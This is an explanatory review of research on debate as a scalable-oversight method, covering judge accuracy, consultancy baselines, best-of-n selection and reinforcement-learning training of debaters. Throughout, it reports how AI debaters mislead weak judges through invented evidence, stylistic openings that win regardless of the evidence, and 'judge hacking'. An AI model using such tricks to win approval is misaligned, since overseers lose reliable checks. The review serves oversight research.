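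The quotation tool also protects the judge from invented evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. This would resemble the situation in Chen and colleagues' theorem, where a judge who can't check anything may learn nothing from a debate.

Hiding text from the judge is a reasonable way to simulate one real problem, which is that an AI system may have read far more than its supervisor. But a supervisor may also have all the evidence and be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested both situations with nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level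 science and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters could.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models judged the debates. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered the question alone. The last column covers the five text-only sets with nothing hidden.

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
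| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate clearly helped only one of the four, and it introduced errors for two others. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them and could still be misled. Even where debate helped judges who couldn't see the article, every judge did better when it could just read the article.

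Several attempts to help the judges failed. Neither examples of good verdicts nor extra rounds of debate made a significant difference. Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict often made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also think models get much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. If so, training the judges might help.

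Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. The effect appeared on questions where the article was hidden from the judge, with no clear trend on the others, so Khan and colleagues' finding may depend largely on the judge's need for quotations.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate beat consultancy in all these task types, including those where it didn't beat the judge working alone. How much this counts in debate's favour depends on whether consultancy is a sensible alternative. The consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, but a capable model that could choose its answer would be wrong much less often. On the text questions with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the right answer 84% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore call consultancy a weak baseline, and would have found a clear win over the judge working alone more convincing.

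Michael and colleagues chose the even split to give consultancy and debate the same starting point and to model the worst case of training on human approval. That case is worse if people can't detect a lie without an opponent's help. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people weren't confident in their answer, a model could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident in the right answer. Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped models.

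Kenton and colleagues tested two setups in which a model defends the answer it prefers. In open consultancy, an idea they took from the researcher Fabien Roger, the model argues alone, while in open debate a second model has to argue against it. Judges of open consultancies were about equally likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges somewhat more likely to reject right answers and much more likely to reject wrong ones.

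The better method then depends on how the verdict is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct 77% of the time in consultancy and 76% in debate, so someone who only wants answers might as well leave out the opponent. But the consultancy verdict is useless as a reward, because a right answer is no more likely to win than a wrong one, whereas in debate it is 35 percentage points more likely to win.

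### Code and puzzles with nothing hidden

The 2026 experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. The models defend positions they chose themselves rather than assigned ones. In a debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. Both defend their positions in rebuttals, and then a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

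The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A computer can check the answers to both.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that the judge recognises with the share of solutions it calls correct that really are. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for incorrect solutions, which penalises a judge that calls every solution correct. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

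| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate improved the first three judges' scores by 14 to 16 points. A simpler prompt reduced the Qwen3.5-35B judge's gain to 7 points by improving its performance in consultancy. The changes for the last two judges could easily be due to chance. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the benefit doesn't come merely from reading more text.

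Debate helped mainly by reducing false acceptances. A proposer's explanation of a puzzle helped the judge recognise a correct rule, but it also made an incorrect rule more convincing. The critic could point to a grid that an incorrect rule didn't fit. Opus 4.5, however, had been too reluctant to accept correct solutions when it saw them without arguments, and its largest change was to accept more of them.

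### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues found that pairs of critics and judges benefited only when the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was when shown only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

A stronger critic does not guarantee the first condition. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, and all five debater models were better at checking. They solved 60% to 74% of problems but recognised whether a solution was right 76% to 91% of the time. However, checking is easier for the judge too. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better than its judge by less than a percentage point, so neither could help its judge much.

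To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Judges in the three successful pairs did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% in consultancy to 25–53% in debate, and the gpt-oss judge's rate fell even further. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful without changing its score.

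Both conditions held for three pairs and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as the greater overall ability of the successful models.

A later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), raises more doubt about the second condition. On programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge, one of those that benefited from debate, had a recall (a measure of how often its verdicts are right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

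The high rates of checking cover only correct verdicts, so they don't contradict this. A judge could check its work when the critic was right and still repeat the critic's mistakes. Critics are also more likely to be wrong on difficult problems, where any judge would do worse, so the drop in recall isn't entirely due to misplaced trust. In all three successful pairs, however, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge had copied the critic.

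The June account adds mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of model and subject. The gpt-oss judge, which hadn't benefited from debate on programming, improved on mathematics from 0.682 in consultancy to 0.746 in debate. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with no arguments. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only undid that effect. The Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.641 with the solution alone, 0.535 in consultancy and 0.690 in debate, so about two thirds of debate's lead over consultancy came from consultancy making the judge less accurate than it was with the solution alone.

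### The objection that this isn't debate

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, wrote in a comment on the post that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". In his view, scalable oversight has to work when models are trying to win, and a critic that is free to agree doesn't test this. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side, at Kenton's suggestion, to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They hope to train models with both versions.

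They also described how rewards might work in their version. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if both are wrong. This would give the critic less reason to invent objections than a zero-sum game does. But when both are wrong, the judge would have to discover it with no opponent to point out the mistake.

The results can show only a limited amount about incentives because these critics were not rewarded for getting correct solutions rejected. Their mistakes were mostly failures to object, so a judge that copies them does fairly well. If critics gained from every rejection, a judge that copied them would let them win with false objections.

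Michael also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. A judge that guesses at random scores higher if it says "correct" half the time than if it says it 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect was small. On programming, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 79% of solutions in debate and 86% in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would differ by about 1 point of macro-F1, while the difference they had measured was 14 points.

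Simpler measures support them. In the three successful pairs, accuracy rose by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 13 to 14 points, so 1 - *a* - *b*, the reward for being right in the earlier payoff model, rose by 0.26 to 0.29. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points, which fits these figures only as a share of all solutions. As a share of wrong solutions, the fall is roughly 23 to 28 points, so the critic strengthened the incentive considerably more than the smaller figure suggests.

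### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

All these judges were at most a generation or so behind the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as the gap widens. They treated debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, and gave models separate Elo ratings for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the chance that the judge wins is:

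1 / (1 + 10^((debater's rating - judge's rating) / 400))

A model has a 50% predicted chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and a 91% chance if its rating is 400 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, partly because debaters play against each other, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Making the judge more capable therefore seems to help more than making the debaters more capable hurts. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, capability made little difference in either role.

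Engels and colleagues used the fitted trends to estimate how often nested oversight succeeds. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they predict success 51.7% of the time for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games.

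Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate therefore leaves hardly any reward for being right, and it approaches 50% as the gap grows. It also extrapolates from debaters that were following prompts and assumes that the debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Asking the debaters to agree

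If a weak judge can't decide between two experts, the experts might settle the question themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed that the experts look for the point causing their disagreement, examine the evidence for it and change their answer if the other side is right. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

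Their model includes explicit limits on judge error. If the experts agree, the judge gives a different answer with probability at most *ε*₁. If they still disagree, the judge chooses something other than their two answers with probability at most *ε*₂, and otherwise picks the right one with probability *q*. Both limits are small. Accuracy is then approximately:

(1 - *ε*₁) × P(both end up right) + (1 - *ε*₂) × P(they still disagree) × *q*

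For a judge with no ability of its own, *q* is 1/2. Debaters with fixed sides never agree, so their judge is right about half the time. If experts who can change their minds both end up right in 60% of cases and still disagree in 2%, the same judge is right about 61% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough, if the experts' confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right.

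The test used 620 difficult academic questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better of the two models | 64.6% |

Debate did worst on the hardest questions, where GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time. If it was choosing between the debaters' two answers, it usually chose the wrong one, and a debater would have done better by defending the wrong answer. Discussion helped the weakest judges most. In a separate comparison with more capable judges, debate did slightly better than discussion.

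The discussion replaced the judge's errors with the experts' own. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. But in more than a third of cases the models had agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge almost never caught the mistake.

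Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and they didn't train any models. This judge's verdict would be nearly useless as a training reward because the judge accepts almost every shared answer, right or wrong, so *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0. Two models rewarded for its approval would learn to agree, but they would have no incentive to choose the correct answer.

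## How judge errors grow as debaters search harder for winning arguments

A debater gains an advantage by finding a judge's systematic errors, and a harder search finds more of them. Measuring this by retraining debaters at many levels of optimisation pressure would take a lot of compute. Researchers can instead keep the same models and vary how selectively they choose among the models' outputs.

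### Best-of-n selection and quantilising

In best-of-*n* selection, a debater writes *n* answers and submits the one that the judge scores highest. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure.

Suppose a model can give 50 different answers to a question, and ten of them are correct. The judge gives most wrong answers low scores, but two wrong answers exploit its errors and score higher than any correct one. The model draws *n* answers at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the one with the highest score. It submits a correct answer if it draws at least one correct answer and neither of those two wrong ones, which has probability (48/50)^*n* - (38/50)^*n*.

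| *n* | Submits a correct answer | Submits an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 56% | 18% |
| 10 | 60% | 34% |
| 20 | 44% | 56% |
| 50 | 13% | 87% |

The average score rises with every increase in *n*, so a developer who watched only the win rate would see steady progress. Accuracy rises at first, because most high-scoring answers are correct, and then falls as more of them exploit the judge's errors. Researchers call this over-fitting to the judge.

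A quantiliser, which Taylor introduced in 2016, ranks all the options and picks one at random from a top percentage of them. In the example, picking from the top 24% gives a correct answer 83% of the time, because ten of the top twelve answers are correct. Picking from the top 10% gives a correct answer 60% of the time, and picking from the top 4% never gives one.

A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% of arguments can't make any argument more than ten times as likely as random choice would. If one in 1,000 random arguments would fool the judge, at most one in 100 of the quantiliser's arguments will. Best-of-10 selection has the same limit, since each argument gets ten chances to appear. The limit is only useful if random arguments rarely fool the judge.

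### Selection on both sides of a debate

Arcadia Alignment applied best-of-*n* selection to the proposer and the critic separately. In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This tree of possible debates took about 52,500 model calls per problem and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether each solution was correct by answering yes or no. The score for each debate was the probability the judge gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

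Once the tree was complete, the team could calculate the result of any amount of selection without generating more text. The calculation starts at the end of the debate and works backwards:

1. For each critique, the proposer picks the rebuttal that gives its solution the highest score.
2. For each solution, the critic picks the critique that leaves it with the lowest score, taking the coming rebuttal into account.
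3. The proposer picks the solution with the highest remaining score.

Each player chooses from a limited number of samples, so the team could make the proposer very selective and leave the critic's choice random, or the reverse.

The 28 problems came from three sets: competitive programming, the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a proof checker. The team chose problems that Sonnet solved in between 5% and 60% of attempts, which left room for improvement. A computer can check all the solutions, so the team could measure proposal accuracy directly. Khan and colleagues, who also used best-of-*n* selection, had measured judge accuracy.

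### What a critic and a rebuttal changed

With no critic, harder selection raised proposal accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. A judge that helps select correct proposals on one kind of problem can therefore be exploitable on another.

With a critic, the proposer won less often on the programming problems, and its accuracy now rose with selection. A critic also reduced judge hacking (winning by exploiting the judge's errors) on the Lean proofs.

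Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where the proposer's win rate climbed more steeply. The extra turn may have helped the proposer talk the judge out of valid objections. Elasky and colleagues also found little benefit from rebuttals, though they didn't rule out a benefit in training.

A debate also contains more text than a bare solution, which might explain the gains. To test this, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate before answering. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

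The team also let the judge reason before giving its verdict on the programming problems, sampling eight verdicts for each debate. This made the proposer more accurate when there was no critic but changed little otherwise. This judge seems to have benefited more from a stronger model's objections than from more reasoning of its own.

### Why better critiques made little difference

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one had almost no effect on overall proposal accuracy. Choosing the best rebuttal instead of a random one didn't help either. The first result is surprising because, in a zero-sum game, a critic that searches harder should keep the proposer more honest.

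A follow-up analysis separated two ways of using extra critiques, averaging the judge's scores over all of them and picking the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but picking the most damaging critique added very little except on programming problems with rebuttals.

An invented example shows how a critic can help without searching for the best attack.

| Solution | Score with no critique | Scores after three different critiques | Average | Lowest |
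|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.75 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

With no critic, the proposer submits the wrong solution. If it expects a random critique, it submits the correct solution, because that solution's average score is 0.08 higher. A critic that always found the best attack would widen the gap to 0.60, but the proposer would still submit the correct solution.

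The results also varied between problems. Selecting critiques more carefully helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques gave specific inputs on which the program failed. On another problem, even the selected critiques contained no working counterexample, and more careful selection lowered accuracy.

One of the successful critiques shows what selection rewards. The problem asks how long a random walk starting at the centre of a star with *N* arms, each *M* steps long, takes on average to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example provided. A weak critique tested the formula on two arms of length 1, calculated an answer of 6, which matched the formula, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique tested the same case, calculated 4, and brought the score down to 0.

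The correct answer is 5. The walk reaches one end in a single step and then takes four more on average to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the value, and the judge didn't notice the error. Selection had favoured a counterexample that the judge believed, and in this case the counterexample happened to support the right verdict.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training the critic helps. Estimates under heavy selection depend on a few extreme critiques, so they become noisy where a benefit would be largest. A stronger critic may also help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. In some tests with a critic, accuracy started to level off or fall at the highest levels of selection.

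Wu et al. (2026) found in *RLAC* that training a critic together with a model that writes text and code was more effective than using a fixed critic. Because their method includes verification, the critic may gain less from false objections than it would with a judge who only reads arguments.

### Why reinforcement learning may give different results

Best-of-*n* selection chooses among outputs that a model already produces, while reinforcement learning changes the model. Arcadia Alignment thinks a debate method must succeed under selection to work in training, but that succeeding under selection doesn't guarantee it will. The team considers the selection pressure in its experiments strong enough to be informative, because it raised win rates by more than 20 percentage points and sometimes led to judge hacking.

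The biggest difference between selection and reinforcement learning is that selection treats each problem separately, so a phrase that fools the judge on one programming problem doesn't become more common on the next. Reinforcement learning can train the debater to use that phrase routinely, especially if it works on nearly every problem. It can also train the debater to often use arguments that the original model would almost never have written, and that would probably not appear in a sample of 50.

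The team cites Gao and colleagues' finding that accuracy changes with the judge's score in a similar way under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning moves further along the curve. If this holds for debate, whether accuracy is rising or falling should predict more about training than its current level. But Gao and colleagues studied the optimisation of a single model, and it is less clear what the comparison means when two debaters adapt to each other.

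The debaters were also given no private reasoning, in order to save money. Critics often named several supposed flaws, realised that they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By that point the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could think before arguing might have gained more from selection.

When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning, debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with a model judge alone and training with correct answers.

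### Images seen through four cells

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment, an honest debater and a liar chose pixels to show the judge. The experiment compared this debate with a random choice of pixels, but not with consultancy. A 2026 version added consultancy and used quantilisers to vary the players' strength. Its three image sets, of handwritten digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles, had ten classes each. The judge, a small neural network, saw four of the 36 cells in each image. The researchers also made a version of each set without simple statistical differences between the classes, so that a linear classifier could do no better than guess.

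The judge trained on randomly chosen cells and then stayed frozen. In consultancy, an agent named a class and showed the four cells that made the judge most confident in it. In debate, the proposer named a class, and then the proposer and a critic each chose some of the cells, with the critic trying to lower the judge's confidence in that class. A computer found the players' best moves by checking every possibility, so the players weren't trained models.

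At the lowest strength, the players chose cells at random, and the proposer or consultant named the class that the judge favoured on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The table compares the accuracy of the named class at this strength and at full strength. The debate figures are for players who took turns choosing one cell at a time.

| Images | Averaging over random views | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength | Classifier that sees the whole image |
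|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant grew stronger, accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. The judge and the images stayed the same, so the whole loss came from the consultant's search for cells that would mislead the judge.

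Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, but it beat averaging by at most 2.9 points, even with the players at the best strength for each set of images. The judge could have answered much better from four cells. When a helper that knew the whole-image classifier's answer chose the cells, the judge came within 2.3 points of that classifier's accuracy on every set.

The researchers concluded that the critic mostly kept the proposer from producing rare, misleading views. A consultant can choose all four cells, while a proposer chooses only two and has to expect the critic to use the other two to counter any misleading impression. Averaging also protects against misleading views, because one view among 58,905 barely affects the average.

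Averaging worked well here because random cells usually favour the right class. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it, and averaging people's opinions of those lines might give a wrong answer. Debate could then have a larger advantage over averaging, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

A stronger critic generally made the proposer slightly more accurate at naming the class, but it made the judge's own classifications less accurate because the critic chose half of the cells to mislead the judge. A developer who tracked only the judge's classifications might have weakened the critic and made the proposer less honest.

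### Retraining the judge

The frozen judge had learned from randomly chosen cells, but the players chose cells to persuade it, so the researchers trained new judges on the games. In each round, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, which then learned from the correct class. This training is possible only when the correct answers are known.

The researchers also compared three rules for scoring the critic:

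- Under the attack-only rule, the critic names no class and just tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's class. Criticism costs nothing, which could make the judge too sceptical.
- Under the early-naming rule, the critic names a class right after the proposer. The payoff is the judge's score for the proposer's class minus its score for the critic's. The critic therefore has to defend an alternative, but it may also name the same class as the proposer.
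- Under the late-naming rule, the payoff is the same, but the critic names its class only after the judge has seen all four cells.

The table gives results for the unaltered digits, with each player choosing two cells at once. Some judges saw only the cells, while others also saw the classes the players had named.

| Rule | Judge accuracy, cells only | Proposal accuracy, cells only | Judge accuracy, classes visible | Proposal accuracy, classes visible |
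|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Attack only | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Early naming | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Late naming | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

When the debaters named their digits early, the accuracy of judges that saw only the cells fell to about that of a judge that sees random cells. The critic often named the same digit as the proposer, which made the payoff zero whatever they showed, so neither had any reason to choose informative cells. Proposal accuracy remained high, probably because the proposer had to name a digit that would hold up under many different selections of cells.

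Late naming prevents this because the critic can copy the proposer only after both have chosen their cells. Until then, the proposer benefits from showing evidence for its class, and the critic benefits from showing evidence for a rival class. The paper recommends trying this rule with language models, although in its results the rule was no more accurate overall than the other rules.

Once the judge could see the named classes, the choice of rule hardly mattered. The judge learned to accept the proposer's class almost every time, yet the proposer was still right about 94% of the time. If the judge had accepted every claim, the proposer could have named any digit. But the judge had learned from the correct answers to score a claim lower when the cells contradicted it, which removed the incentive for most lies.

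Retraining the judge also removed nearly all of debate's advantage over consultancy. On the altered clothing images, retraining raised accuracy from 50.6% to 75.5% for consultancy and from 73.3% to 75.4% for attack-only debate. These gains are only approximate because the frozen-judge and retrained-judge experiments used different networks and searches. When both methods used the same amount of search, debate's largest lead over consultancy with retrained judges was about 1 point and not statistically significant. Debate seems to have mainly protected the frozen judge from errors that retraining could remove directly.

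In another test, the researchers hid which player had chosen each cell. Under the attack-only rule, this lowered accuracy on the digits from 92.3% to 87.0% for judges that saw only the cells. It made almost no difference for judges that also saw the named classes, so those judges were making little use of the contest between the players.

Retraining the judge can also fail badly. In one design, the judge learned only to predict whether the proposer's class was correct. Its training error fell steadily, but in 10 of 13 runs the proposer ended up right about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This may be because a judge can do well by rejecting everything when most claims are false, which leaves the proposer no incentive to be right. The researchers advise training the judge to predict which answer is correct instead of whether the proposer is right.

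Explanations might help a judge that has the evidence but can't interpret it. The players in these experiments couldn't give any, though one variant let them attach a signal of 0 or 1 to each cell as a very simple substitute. They used the signals mostly to repeat the class that the proposer had already named, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Earlier attempts with language models

In a 2023 update, the AI company Anthropic described an early attempt to train a judge and debaters together. The debaters, based on Claude 2, argued for assigned answers to questions about a passage that the judge couldn't see. Each wrote one argument without reading the other's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the debaters for persuading the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 training questions.

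On 500 new questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The first judge had therefore become better at using the arguments, not just at guessing the answers.

In initial experiments with an untrained judge, the debaters found a stylistic trick. A debater defending the wrong answer would begin by admitting that the right one looked correct at first glance, then say that a closer reading supported its own. The judge favoured this opening regardless of the evidence. The trick stopped being a problem once the judge was also being trained.

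Best-of-*n* selection made the debaters more persuasive even after reinforcement learning, so the training had not used up the ways to influence the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, and a large difference in strength between the two sides made it much less accurate. Retraining reduced this weakness but didn't remove it. As a next step, Anthropic suggested training a judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new kind of task.

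In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) corrected the judge once, before training the debaters. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, at first agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. They trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy, and then left it unchanged.

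The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, and again argued about hidden stories. At each turn, the model being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident at the end. The fully trained model won 67% of debates against versions from different stages of training, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated earlier debates.

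Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved (p < 10⁻⁶). In experiments with assigned sides, this increases the advantage of defending the right answer by 8 points. Consultants' win rate also rose, from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate in consultancy.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested which parts of debate were useful. The table shows average judge accuracy over all stages of training.

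| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, with separate verdicts averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point lead over a single consultant came from having arguments for both answers and being able to compare them. Everything else, including the debaters' replies to each other, accounted for the other 2 points. Single-turn debates, which allowed no replies, were as accurate as two-turn debates. This resembles the later finding that a critic could help without searching for the most damaging critique.

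But training did change what the models wrote. Debaters nearly doubled how much they quoted from the story. Consultants quoted about 70% less, though this trend was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first.

The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used as a judge in training. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. Much of what the consultants had learned seems to have worked only on the judge they trained against.

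## Training debaters by reinforcement learning against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side during training, so their experiment couldn't show whether debate leads a proposer to choose better answers. In 2026, two teams trained proposers that chose their own answers against fixed judges. Proposal accuracy rose in both studies, but one judge stayed fairly reliable while the other rejected more and more correct answers. A third team trained debaters for prover-estimator debate, but they learned very little.

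### Gemini debaters and a smaller judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those in AIME, an American school competition. The same model played both the proposer and the critic, with different instructions for each role. It reasoned before each turn, but the opponent and the judge received only its statement, not the reasoning.

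The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. On its own, it solved about two thirds of the problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The team compared four ways of rewarding the proposer:

- With no critic, the judge read the solution and decided whether the answer was correct. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).
- With one critique, the judge read the solution and an objection to it.
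- With a critique and a rebuttal, the proposer also replied to the objection.
- With true answers, a program checked the final answer and no judge took part. This gave an approximate upper limit for the other methods.

In every setup with a judge, the reward was the average of eight verdicts. The team used the true answers only to measure results, except in the last setup.

The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. This takes away some of debate's theoretical advantage, because a proposer can make a mistake and still reach the right answer. A critic who finds a real flaw therefore hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

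### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which they calculated from four counts:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* - *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*) × (*TP* + *FN*) × (*TN* + *FP*) × (*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores -1.

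Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. One judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Another accepts all the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Both are right 80% of the time, but the correlation between verdict and correctness is 0.54 for the stricter judge and 0.40 for the lenient one.

The coefficient is closely related to the earlier payoff model. If *π* is the share of answers that are correct and *q* is the share that the judge accepts, then

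MCC = (1 - *a* - *b*) × √(*π* × (1 - *π*) / (*q* × (1 - *q*)))

A positive coefficient therefore means that a correct answer is more likely to win than a wrong one. Its size measures the incentive less exactly, because it also depends on how often the proposer is right. If *a* and *b* both stay at 0.1 while the proposer's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.62, even though the reward for being right hasn't changed.

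Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as evidence of judge hacking. Higher accuracy can also lower the coefficient, but this effect was probably small in their runs. With the same error rates, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower it by about 0.03.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
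| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic gained 2.1 percentage points, about 45% of the 4.7 points gained by using true answers. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the peak without a critic, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because the calculation treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is also uncertain because the result with true answers, which serves as the upper limit, comes from a single run.

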